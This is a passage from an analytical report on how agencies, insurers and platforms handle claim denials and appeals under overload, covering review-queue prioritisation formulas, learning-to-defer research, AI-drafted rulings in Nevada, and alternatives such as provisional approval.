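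| Non-emergency ambulance rides | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |

Equipment denials have the highest reversal rate on appeal, but the share of all denials overturned is five times as high for ambulance denials as for equipment denials. Neither column shows how many denials were wrongful.

In New York, the share of appealed denials that were reversed rose from 38 percent in 2019 to almost 53 percent in 2025, according to a JAMA study reported by Healthcare Dive. Insurers may have made worse decisions, or patients and doctors may have become better at choosing and arguing their appeals.

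### Who appeals

Appeals are even rarer in the private plans that Americans buy under the Affordable Care Act, where fewer than 1 percent of people with a refused claim appealed in 2023, according to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*. Refusals are common. In a January 2026 poll cited in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), a third of insured adults said that in the past two years an insurer had refused to cover care or medication their doctor prescribed.

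Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* attributes the low number of appeals partly to patients' difficulty in understanding the "Explanation of Benefits", the statement an insurer sends after processing a claim. Some patients may understand it and still decide that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. If a refused test cost $150 and the patient sees an even chance of winning, an appeal is worth $75 on average and might take an afternoon. Not appealing in such a case is weak evidence that the claim was invalid. Patients have more reason to appeal a refusal of expensive treatment, but they may be too ill to do so.

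Meta's Oversight Board noticed a similar gap between regions. It received fewer appeals from Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East than from other parts of the world, but believed that users there had more problems with Facebook. If so, an institution that relied only on complaints to find its mistakes would have paid too little attention to these regions.

### How unread denials come back

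Appeals also take up reviewers' time. The invented benefits agency whose claims doubled had no time to read 2,800 of them each week. Suppose it denies all of these unread and a fifth of the claimants appeal. If the same staff handle appeals and spend 40 minutes on each, twice as long as on a first review, the 560 appeals take 373 of their 1,200 hours. They then have time for only 2,480 first reviews a week instead of 3,600, so the agency denies another 1,120 claims unread, and a fifth of those claimants appeal too.

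If claims stay at the higher level, the number of unread denials settles at:

weekly unread denials = original shortfall / (1 − share appealed × appeal time / first-review time)

With these numbers, the result is about 4,670 a week, two-thirds more than the agency started with. At the Medicare Advantage appeal rate of 11.5 percent, it would be about 3,640. If half the claimants appealed, the denominator would be zero, because each unread denial would create as much work as it saved.

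Appeals arrive weeks after the denials, so at first the agency appears to have solved its problem. Denying claims unread does save the agency time as long as few people appeal. Reading the original 2,800 claims would have taken 933 hours, compared with 373 hours for the appeals. The agency saves that time by never reading the claims of people who do not appeal, including those who were entitled to the benefit.

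### YouTube in 2020

YouTube faced a similar problem when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers at home. Creators can appeal the removal of a video much as claimants can appeal a refused claim. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos, knowing that many would get no human review and that some would be harmless. The alternative was to remove only as much as its remaining reviewers could check, which would have left some harmful videos online.

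Between April and June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Software was the first to detect 95 percent of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reported that the number of videos YouTube put back rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The reversal rate therefore doubled from 25 to 50 percent. Removals had also roughly doubled, so creators were about as likely to appeal as before but twice as likely to win. This suggests the software was probably making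 mistakes more often, as YouTube had expected.

Creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals, so these figures only place the share of wrongful removals between about 1 and 99 percent. Many of the creators who did not appeal may have posted spam and had no grounds to appeal.

YouTube prepared for the second surge by assigning extra resources to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a creator's account, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. There was only one appeal for every 35 removals, so reviewing appeals took much less human work than checking everything beforehand. But creators who did not appeal lost their videos even when the software was wrong.

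### Appeals that Meta closed

Meta also ran short of reviewers in 2020, but it reviewed fewer appeals. In one case, a human reviewer removed a Facebook post about an alleged threat of genocide against India's Sikhs, and the removal triggered an automatic restriction on the user's account. According to the Oversight Board, Facebook told the user it could not review the appeal because COVID-19 had temporarily reduced its capacity. Facebook found that the removal was a mistake and restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

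Automatic closures continued after the pandemic, as the Holocaust-denial case from 2023 showed. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) covers a case about an AI-generated nude image of a woman resembling an Indian public figure. Meta explained that it could automatically close a report if its technology did not detect a high likelihood of a violation and nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours. The only exception was for child sexual abuse material. A user reported the image on Instagram, but nobody reviewed the report in time and it was closed. The user appealed, and Meta's systems automatically closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

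Under this rule, a post stays up by default. If the software fails to recognise a certain kind of abusive image, it gives reports of those images low scores, which allow the reports to expire. An appeal through the same process does little to correct the mistake.

Automated systems can reject appeals as well as remove posts. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Meta lowered the score at which its software removed violent content. Quartz reports that in one case the software removed a post and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier's score and without human review.

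In a later case, users reported a video of a captive held by Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Meta did not prioritise the reports for human review and closed an appeal without reviewing it, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024). After the Board asked about the video, Meta removed it and penalised the account that posted it.

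The Board chooses which cases to hear, so these examples can't show how often automatic closure leaves a mistake uncorrected. Sometimes the original decision is right. The ruling on the Indian image also covered an image resembling an American public figure. Meta's systems automatically removed that image and closed the poster's appeal, and the Board agreed with the removal.

When Meta closes an appeal automatically, the user may not realise that nobody has looked at it. Meta says it sends these users a message telling them the result is a standard decision made by its technology. The Oversight Board was concerned about automatic closure for sexual images made without consent, where even a 48-hour wait can do serious harm. It considered whether Meta should exempt such content, but said it knew too little about how Meta used automatic closure elsewhere to make a general recommendation.

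Successful appeals may not fix the cause of the mistakes. Meta added a political cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a bank of banned images, and its software removed every copy it found. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed and 98 percent of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, so the software could keep removing it from other people's accounts. If Meta had investigated the first few successful appeals, it could have spared most of these users the need to appeal.

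### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Nevada's employment agency has tried to speed up appeals over unemployment benefits by having software draft the rulings. The pandemic had left it with a massive backlog and too few referees, the officials who hear appeals. The agency began working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

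A referee still holds the hearing, where all sides give evidence, and the agency then gives the software a transcript and any case documents. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant material and drafts a ruling. The referee then checks the findings and the law, and the ruling takes effect only if the referee signs it.

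The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the AI tool takes five minutes to produce a draft. The outlet also reports that an agency official had earlier compared this with the three hours a referee takes, on average, to review a hearing and write a decision. That comparison left out the human check, which the agency now expects to take 10 to 30 minutes. The total of 15 to 35 minutes is still far less than three hours. But the agency also says that some simple cases take only 10 minutes without AI, so the tool might save no time on those. The tool also doesn't shorten the hearings.

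The $2.6 million project took longer than planned because the drafts were not accurate enough. In the agency's tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use information from every document. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed. The contract requires at least nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers.

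The 90 percent standard counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 claimants who appeal deserve to win. If the tool drafted refusals for 100 of them and got every other case right, it would meet the standard despite being wrong about half the people with good cases. The referees would then have to catch those mistakes.

Referees are better placed to check the draft than a doctor who signs a batch of denials, because they have heard the evidence. But the draft may still influence them. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers could trust it too much. State senator Skip Daly made the same point: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If another surge cut the check from 30 minutes to 10, a referee might have time to read the draft but not to compare it with a long transcript.

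On 10 March 2026, Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* reported that the agency still planned to introduce the tool within weeks. The Nevada Independent's opinion column *Wrong answers, faster* describes the tool as already in use and says claimants cannot opt out. The pandemic backlog had subsided by then, so the tool's effect on accuracy during a surge remains untested.

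### Appeals written with AI

Claimants are using AI too. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, offers a free tool that analyses a patient's denial letter, searches the insurance policy and medical research, and drafts an appeal, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI vs. AI*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes a company called Claimable, which uses a language model trained on insurance law, legal precedents and medical literature, and sends the appeal letters to insurers itself. Both could help patients who would otherwise give up because they can't understand the insurer's letter.

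The Medicare Advantage figures show no surge in appeals up to 2024, when the share appealed was slightly lower than the year before. More recent evidence comes mainly from ombudsmen and similar bodies, which handle complaints about companies and public authorities. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54 percent in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490 (European Ombudsman, 2026). The rise is thought to be partly due to AI tools suggesting the office to people who need help with the EU administration. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 percent on a year earlier, and said it was seeing more use of AI.

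In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum collected three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad upward trend. He thinks AI is a likely cause but calls the evidence circumstantial, since people may also have more to complain about. He also cites an American study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18 percent of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Some of the people who used AI would have complained anyway, so that figure does not show how many extra complaints AI has caused.

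Other factors can affect the number of complaints more than AI does. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, received 73,700 complaints between July and September 2024 and 46,300 in the same months of 2025. It attributes the fall to a new charge for professional representatives, such as claims management companies, which then brought fewer cases. The cases they did bring were more likely to succeed, which suggests that the representatives had started to screen out weak ones.

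AI adds to the work on each case. The Financial Ombudsman Service estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35 percent of responses to its initial assessments. Some responses were clearer, but others contained invented laws or past decisions that caseworkers had to check. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) describes professional representatives submitting more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Harris, the service's chief operating officer, also says that AI has helped people with language barriers or neurodevelopmental conditions explain what happened to them.

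It is harder to establish whether AI improves a claimant's chances. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) describes research by Sang and Bae in which complaints to the CFPB written with ChatGPT differed measurably in language from other complaints, but different language does not necessarily make a case stronger. Simons (2026) reports in *AI 'industrialising' complaints and poor service blamed for rising PMI and protection* that complaints about health insurance in Britain rose while the share upheld dipped. Advisers blamed both AI and poor service. CustomerSure, which sells customer-feedback software, reports the same pattern at one landlord, Beyond Housing.

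More people can benefit even when the success rate falls. Suppose an ombudsman used to receive 1,000 complaints a month and uphold 400. With AI, it receives 1,500 and upholds 480. The success rate has fallen from 40 to 32 percent, but 80 more people get a remedy. The office also has to read 500 more complaints, about six for each additional success. If it has no spare capacity, everyone waits longer, including people with urgent cases who wrote a single clear page themselves.

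Whether reviewing more appeals is worth the delay depends on how much harm the additional successful appeals prevent and how much harm the delay causes. Reading six appeals to correct one mistake seems worthwhile for refused cancer treatment. It may not be for a disputed bank charge of a few pounds, particularly if it delays cases that concern someone's home. An institution that caused many of the appeals by denying claims without reading them has a weak argument for making it harder to appeal.

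An agency can reasonably ask people to be brief. Ombudsman Western Australia advises agencies that it doesn't matter whether someone used AI, provided they can understand the problem. A short form asking what the decision got wrong and what evidence supports the claimant would discourage 200-page submissions without penalising anyone for getting help. But a claimant can only fill in the form if the denial notice gave a real reason.

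## How to decide which cases a person reviews first

Most people who receive a denial never appeal, so for many of them the first review is the only chance to catch a mistake. When reviewers cannot read every file in time, the order in which the agency queues the files determines who misses that chance.

An agency can tell its reviewers to take cases in order of arrival, or to start with the earliest deadline. It can also start with the cases on which the software is least certain, which in a yes-or-no decision means those it rates close to 50 percent. A fourth option is to start where an hour of review prevents the most harm. For that, the agency needs a score for each case:

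priority score = p × h × c / t

Here p is the chance of a wrongful denial if nobody reviews the case, h is the harm that denial would do, c is the chance that a review corrects it, and t is the number of hours the review takes.

### Four orders compared

In this invented example, software has marked three kinds of claim for denial, and each denial takes effect unless a reviewer stops it. Harm is measured on a scale where 100 might represent a week of missed dialysis. Reviewers correct 80 percent of the wrongful denials they read, so c is 0.8 throughout.

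| Claim | p | h | Review time | Harm averted per review | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical transport | 0.10 | 100 | 30 minutes | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Rent support | 0.30 | 40 | 20 minutes | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| Small refund | 0.50 | 4 | 10 minutes | 1.6 | 9.6 |

Sorting cases by uncertainty would put medical transport last and the refund first, because the refund's proposed denial is as likely to be wrong as right. Uncertainty indicates where the software may be mistaken, but not how much a mistake would harm the claimant.

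Now suppose that 30 claims of each kind are waiting. Reading them all would take 30 hours, and the reviewers have ten.

| Order | Claims read in ten hours | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival, with the three kinds evenly mixed | 10 of each | 192 |
| Earliest deadline, if refunds are due first and transport next | 30 refunds, 10 transport | 128 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 30 refunds, 15 rent | 192 |
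| Highest priority score | 30 rent | 288 |

With the priority score, reviewers avert half of the harm that a full review would avert, in a third of the hours. But they read none of the 30 denied transport claims, which are the high-risk cases in the example, and on average three of those denials are wrongful. The score treats one week of missed dialysis as equal to 25 lost refunds, and many people would not accept any number of lost refunds as equal to a week of missed dialysis.

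An agency that agrees with them could first review every case above a certain level of harm and rank only the rest. Here, reviewers would spend all ten hours on transport, read 20 of the 30 claims and avert 160 units of harm instead of 288. Whether that is better depends on whether it makes sense to add up such different harms.

### Why deadline order fails in overload

If every claim has the same time limit, deadline order is the same as order of arrival. When limits differ, a single reviewer who takes the case with the earliest deadline first will finish all the waiting cases on time if any order makes that possible.

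In an overload, no order can meet every deadline, and deadline order can miss most of them. Suppose five files each take two hours and are due in two, three, four, five and six hours. A reviewer who works in deadline order finishes only the first on time, because the second runs an hour late and delays the rest. If the reviewer skips the second and fourth files, the other three claimants all get a review in time.

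Software could remove a file from the queue once nobody can finish it on time, which would also save three of the five. But the agency would then let due dates determine who loses, without considering what each person stands to lose. A legal deadline is often a poor guide to when harm will happen. A tenant facing eviction on Friday may have a claim that the agency does not have to decide until the following Wednesday.

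### Cases that never reach the top

Ranking by score has a different weakness. If higher-scoring rent claims keep arriving fast enough to fill the reviewers' hours, the reviewers will never get to the refund cases.

The usual remedy is an ageing rule, which adds points for each day a case has waited. At four points a day, a refund that starts at 9.6 points moves ahead of any rent claim that arrives at least 4.8 days after it. But the rule adds no reviewer time, so each refund that moves up pushes another case back, and in a long surge some cases will still reach their deadline unread.

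Alternatively, the agency can reserve a fixed share of hours for low-ranked cases. If the reviewers in the example gave one of their ten hours to refunds, they would read six and avert 9.6 units of harm in that hour instead of 28.8. The total would fall from 288 to about 269, or 7 percent, which seems a modest loss if it keeps the agency from ignoring a whole class of claimants.

### Fast tracks for severe illness

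The US Social Security Administration has several fast tracks for disability benefit claims. Since 2008 its Compassionate Allowances list has named diseases that clearly meet its definition of disability, including many advanced cancers and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), and software searches new applications for them. Staff also flag terminal illnesses for faster handling. On a third track, Quick Disability Determinations, a predictive model picks out applications that are very likely to succeed and easy to verify. Examiners on this track can approve claims but not deny them, and any claim they cannot approve in full returns to the ordinary process.

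Unread applications stay in the queue, so these schemes affect how long people wait rather than whether they get a review. In a queue like this, h should be the harm done by each additional week of waiting.

The disease list mostly reflects severity, whereas the predictive model also favours applications that are quick to process. Both work best for people with a clear diagnosis and complete records. Someone just as ill may wait in the ordinary queue if their doctors have not yet named the disease or their records are scattered across several clinics.

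### Learning to defer

In an approach called learning to defer, developers use data to train a system to either decide a case itself or pass it to a person. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020 in their paper *To Defer or Not to Defer?*.

In the basic version, the system incurs a penalty whenever the decision-maker it chose is wrong. It therefore learns to compare its own likely accuracy with the person's, instead of using only its own uncertainty. A scan too blurred for anyone to read can stay with the software, since a person would do no better.

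This basic version uses something like p and c from the priority score but leaves out h and t. Designers can add h by penalising some mistakes more heavily. Adding reviewers' time is harder, because the early methods used a fixed penalty for referring a case, however busy the reviewers were. According to Saketos and colleagues, Alves and colleagues added individual workload limits in 2024, and Lykouris and Weng combined learning with managing a review queue in 2025.

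In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) worked out the best way to divide cases when each decision-maker must take a fixed share. With one person and one program, the person should get the cases where their advantage over the program is largest. For example, a reviewer might be right on 98 percent of short claims and 80 percent of long ones, while the program is right on 95 and 55 percent. The reviewer should read the long claims, where they add 25 percentage points of accuracy, rather than the short ones, where they are more accurate but add only 3.

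With more decision-makers, the rule subtracts a penalty for each one's time from their expected accuracy and gives the case to whoever scores highest. Economists call this penalty a shadow price. In the earlier example, one more reviewer hour would go to transport claims and avert 16 units of harm, so 16 is the shadow price of an hour. An agency could compare that figure with the cost of overtime.

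Wu and colleagues tested their method on several kinds of data, including medical images, bank marketing records and exam questions. In one test, a person and an image-recognition program classified noisy photographs, and there were fewer errors when cases were matched to each one's strengths than when they were assigned at random. On the medical images, with the work split evenly between two programs, the error rate was about 23 percent. It was about 16 percent for a version that had access to the test cases in advance and had no capacity limits.

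The system in these tests learned the right answer immediately after each case, but an agency that denies a claim unread may never find out whether the denial was correct. On the bank records, assigning cases in batches of 100 worked slightly better than assigning them one by one, which suggests that an agency could rank its queue once a day.

### Referring fewer cases as the queue grows

Saketos and colleagues studied what happens when referred cases have to wait. In their model, a language model answers each question, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the question to experts, who are always right. Wrong answers, expert reviews and waiting all carry a penalty. The best policy is to refer an answer if its chance of being right falls below a threshold, and that threshold drops as the queue grows. Once the queue is full, the system must accept even very doubtful answers. If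 the answers were proposed denials, the system would then accept them without human review.

They tested this in simulations built from a language model's answers to mathematics problems and medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and the system used the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. The simulated experts could handle about one in three incoming questions. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers matched, the larger of two models was right only 79 percent of the time. A system that used the level of agreement without adjusting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best system that learned from the experts' corrections.

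The ideal policy would still have accepted those answers. In these tests, a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of a review, so under the researchers' formula the threshold could never exceed about 69 percent, even if the experts were idle. Here too, much depends on the penalty someone assigns to a mistake. If it were 100 times the penalty of a review, the ceiling would be about 99 percent.

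The system also finds out whether an answer was right only if it refers that answer to an expert, a problem any claims office would share. A few lucky early results can make it overestimate its accuracy on one kind of question. It then stops referring those questions, so it gets no reviews that could correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by having the system assume low accuracy until expert reviews show otherwise.

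### Accepting more errors to fit capacity

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, use another method, conformal prediction, to choose which cases to refer. It produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The developer picks an error allowance, such as 10 percent, and uses past cases to adjust the method so that the set contains the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. If the set for a claim contains only "entitled" or only "not entitled", software decides. If it contains both or neither, the claim goes to a person.

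A guarantee that covers all cases together can hold even when the method fails on rare ones. If 2 percent of claims belong to a rare class, the method could miss every one of them and still be right 98 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues tested the method on 15 public datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and hospital readmissions. The ordinary version, which applies the 10 percent error allowance to all cases together, included the right answer for an average of only 30.5 percent of cases in the rarer class. Applying the allowance to each class separately raised that figure to 92.2 percent.

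Protecting the rare cases tripled referrals, from 12.5 to 38.3 percent of all cases. At that rate, the invented benefits agency from earlier would refer about 3,060 of its 8,000 claims in a normal week, which its reviewers could handle. When claims doubled, it would refer about 6,130, but its reviewers can properly review only 3,600.

For this situation, Singh and colleagues propose raising the error allowance until referrals fit the reviewers' capacity. This is a formal version of reduced review in a surge. If 8,000 of the 16,000 claimants were entitled, raising the allowance from 10 to 20 percent would mean the method could leave out the right answer for about 1,600 entitled people a week, up from about 800. The guarantee still holds, but only at the weaker 20 percent level. One advantage over hurried reading is that the allowance is set in the system's settings, so an auditor can find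 out when it changed.

Singh and colleagues did not test this step, because all their experiments used a 10 percent allowance. If the allowance rises too far, referrals may start to increase again, because some sets become empty and the system refers those cases too. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling past ones, which is least likely when a recession or a change in the law has brought in different claimants.

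### Tired reviewers

In their calculations, referral saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18 percent of the time. They kept that rate constant but acknowledged that it would probably rise over a long shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when the usual number was about 50.

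Zhang and colleagues built FALCON, a system that counts how many cases a person has handled and allows for their likely tiredness before referring another. They tested it with simulated reviewers, whose accuracy rose briefly at the start of a session and then declined. The tasks were to classify everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and the emotions that photographs convey. Averaged over different divisions of work between person and software, FALCON beat the best of four earlier methods by about 1 to 3 percentage points. On the everyday images, its lead grew to between 4 and 5 points when the reviewers tired so rapidly that their accuracy fell from above 90 percent to below 50 within 80 images.

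Real reviewers' performance may decline more gradually. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which the correct recall rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings. If c fell in the same proportion, from 0.8 to about 0.68, every score in the earlier example would drop by 15 percent and the order would stay the same. An agency would still do better to review its highest-scoring cases at the start of a shift.

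FALCON leaves more cases to the software when the reviewer is tired. That is reasonable for sorting photographs, but if the software can deny claims, people whose files come up late in the day will be more likely to get an unreviewed denial. A break or a change of reviewer would avoid this.

### When the queue is lopsided

The choice of cases can also affect how well people judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning to defer can send people a very uneven mix of cases. In one set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3 percent of the training images. Three systems each referred about a tenth of all the images they saw, but between 38 and 48 percent of the images in that class.

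They then asked people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, and analysed the answers of 226 participants. When half the images were smooth, participants classified 72 percent of the smooth ones correctly. When 90 percent were smooth, they classified 62 percent of them correctly. The same thing happened when the other class dominated. One possible reason is that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers.

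If claims reviewers behaved this way, a queue of mostly wrongful denials might lead them to uphold some just because they had overturned so many. But these participants were not professionals, and they received no feedback. Research on airport screening and mammography has found the opposite, that people overlook whatever is rare. Either way, an agency could reasonably tell reviewers what mix of cases to expect, as Pesenti and colleagues also suggest.

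### Protecting the quality of a review

Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a model's prediction gave answers closer to it. An agency can hide the proposed denial until the reviewer has recorded a first judgment, then reveal it in case it reflects something the reviewer missed. The pathologists in the time-pressure experiment described earlier worked in this order, and bad advice seldom changed their correct answers.

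A case's place in the queue can also reveal the suggestion, because a reviewer who knows that the most likely mistakes are at the top has a hint before opening the file. If the agency shuffles each day's batch, reviewers read the same cases without that hint.

The agency should also reserve some reviews for cases chosen at random from those it would otherwise leave unread. Without them, it cannot learn whether the software is wrong about claims it rates as safe. Five percent of the invented agency's weekly capacity is 180 reviews. If 18 of those 180 proposed denials were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 6 and 15 percent. If all 180 were transport claims, that estimate would be precise enough to distinguish a p of 0.10 from a p of 0.18, the value at which transport would rank equally with rent support.

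Specialist reviewers can change the ranking too. If someone who handles medical transport every day needs only 15 minutes for a claim and corrects 95 percent of wrongful denials, the score for transport rises from 16 to 38. That specialist should read transport claims first, even though a general reviewer should start with rent. The rule that Wu and colleagues derived implies that an agency should keep its specialists for the cases where they add the most compared with other reviewers, even if they are better at every type of case.

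### Who decides how much harm counts

An agency can estimate p, c and t from data, but setting the harm value h requires a judgment about what matters. If the agency bases h only on its own costs, it will give priority to people who are likely to appeal or sue. A legislature, or a panel that includes claimants' advocates, could instead publish a table of harm values that outsiders can challenge. Any table will be crude, because losing a $300 refund may be a minor annoyance for one household and the loss of a month's food money for another.

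The agency could ask people whether they are about to lose their home or run out of medicine. Some will exaggerate once they learn that a "yes" moves them up the queue, and reviewers don't have time to check their answers. Others will not realise what they need to say. In an extreme case, people could reach Bank of America's hardship exception only through an intermediary such as a politician or a lawyer. Existing records, such as dialysis claims or eviction filings, reduce the need to ask, but some people at risk will not appear in them.

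Ranking can also unintentionally put some groups at a disadvantage. Suppose 30 percent of proposed denials are wrongful in each of two groups, but 20 percent of the wrongly refused people appeal in the first group and only 5 percent in the second. If all of these appeals succeed and the agency estimates p from them, its estimates will be 6 percent for the first group and 1.5 percent for the second. People in the second group will then get a quarter of the priority for the same claim. Random reviews avoid this distortion because they don't depend on who appeals.

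Dividing by t disadvantages people whose files take longer to read. If a rent claim includes documents in another language and takes 40 minutes instead of 20, its score falls from 28.8 to 14.4, below the score for medical transport. The agency could instead use the average time for each type of claim, but reviewers would then complete somewhat fewer reviews.

An agency can use the random reviews to test whether its ranking is unfair, because they show how many wrongful denials each group has among the files that would otherwise go unread. This is a better test than comparing how often reviewers read each group's proposed denials. Reviewers may read one group's denials less often only because those denials contain fewer mistakes or involve less serious harm.

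## What to do instead of denying when the queue is full

Even the best ranking leaves some files unread. When claims doubled at the invented benefits agency, 2,800 cases a week went without a review. The agency has at least seven alternatives to denying them, though each burdens someone.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | What to prepare | When to start and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the deadline | Claimants, who wait longer | Legal power to extend, and a notice with the new date | Start before the queue fills; stop on a fixed date |
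| Approve provisionally | The payer, and claimants who must later repay | Identity checks, rules on repayment, staff for later reviews | Start when a case passes its deadline; stop when someone decides it |
| Continue existing benefits during an appeal | The payer, and claimants who lose and must repay | Software that can postpone a cut-off | Start with the appeal; stop with the ruling |
| Approve low-value cases outright | The payer | A value limit, and a cap per person | Start when a review costs more than it saves; stop when reviewers catch up |
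| Suspend optional checks | The payer, and claimants if later checks find errors | A list of checks, ranked by how many errors each one finds | Start when the queue nears its limit; stop before the postponed checks become unmanageable |
| Borrow trained reviewers | The offices that lend them | Training, software access and signed agreements | Start on a forecast; stop when the queue is back to normal |
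| Limit intake | People who have not yet applied | Protected filing dates, and exemptions for urgent claims | Start as a last resort; stop on a fixed date |

In the example, the queue reaches its limit of 3,600 cases about nine days into the surge. An alarm set at 1,800 cases would leave less than five days to find reviewers, so the agency needs a forecast. The agency should also set a lower threshold for stopping a measure than for starting it, perhaps 900 cases, or it may switch the measure on and off every few days. A fixed review date also helps, since Meta was still closing appeals under its pandemic rules three years later.

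California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, forecast its workload poorly in late 2020. It relied on the average of recent weeks' claims, according to a January 2021 report by the California State Auditor. EDD's estimates group had predicted a 21 percent rise in new claims between October and January, but managers did not use that forecast, partly because it had been too high for October.

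Borrowing reviewers takes the most preparation. The hypothetical agency needs about 930 extra hours a week, which 27 trained reviewers could cover by working 35 hours each. If newcomers take twice as long on each file, the agency would need 54 of them.

A simpler option is to approve small claims without review. If a review costs $200 in a surge, reviewing a $150 claim loses money even if the claimant is not entitled to it. But someone who learns the limit could file a thousand $150 claims, so the agency needs a cap per person and should still check a random sample. Innovaccer's plan to approve every WISeR request had no value limit.

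California also stopped accepting new unemployment claims for two weeks during the pandemic, as KTVU's *EDD* reports. If the invented agency did this, its reviewers could clear 7,200 waiting cases. But 32,000 postponed claims could arrive when it reopened, and 12,800 of them would need a review. A pause is worthwhile only if the agency uses it to change something, for example by adding an identity check.

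### The break-even rule

When no reviewer can reach a claim in time, the agency can compare the cost of denying it with the cost of paying it provisionally. Let q be the chance that the claimant is entitled, h the harm of a wrongful denial and L the loss from a wrongful approval. A denial costs q × h on average, and a provisional approval costs (1 − q) × L. Approval is therefore the better choice when q × h is greater than (1 − q) × L, which rearranges to:

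q > L / (L + h)

Suppose the agency pays $300 a week for four weeks before a reviewer reaches the file, and recovers half of the $1,200 if the claimant was not entitled, so L is $600. If a wrongful denial does $3,000 of harm through missed rent and new debts, the threshold is 600 / 3,600, or one in six. The agency should pay even a claim that is probably invalid, as long as the chance of entitlement is above one in six.

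If half of the 2,800 unread claims are valid, denying them all causes 1,400 × $3,000 = $4.2 million of harm a week. Paying them all loses 1,400 × $600 = $840,000. The two amounts are equal, at $1.4 million, when about 467 of the claims are valid.

The agency should apply the rule to each kind of claim separately. If wage records suggest that 300 of the claimants are working full time, perhaps only one in 20 of them is entitled. The agency should not pay these 300 unread just because the average claim in the pile is above the threshold. Instead of denying them unread, it can spend some of its review hours on them and provisionally pay other claims it would have reviewed.

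People who already receive a benefit have a particularly strong case for payment during an appeal. The agency has found them entitled before, so q is probably higher, and they have planned their spending around the money, so h is higher too. However, paying during appeals gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal.

### What organised fraud changes

Suppose a criminal ring adds 5,600 fake claims to the original 2,800. The chance that an unread claim is valid falls from one in two to one in six. The loss from a wrongful approval also rises, because the agency will probably recover nothing from the ring and lose the full $1,200 on each fake claim. L now averages $1,080 across all the invalid claims, and the threshold rises to 26 percent. Paying everyone would lose $7.56 million, while denying everyone would still do $4.2 million of harm.

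An identity check can reverse this result. If it stops 95 percent of the fake claims and wrongly stops 5 percent of real people, 45 percent of the claims that pass are valid. That is above the 19 percent threshold for these claims, so the agency should pay them. The check also stops 70 entitled people, who need a quick way to prove who they are.

Large-scale fraud did happen during the pandemic. Arizona and Nevada at times had more unemployment claims than workers, according to CalMatters (2023). GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud probably totalled $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid. The Department of Labor replied that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud" and objected to its sampling, according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023).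 GAO advised caution in using its own earlier figure of over $60 billion, which was a cruder extrapolation from the regular unemployment programme.

States had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments by May 2023, about 1 percent of the estimated total, so it is reasonable to assume that a fraud ring repays nothing.

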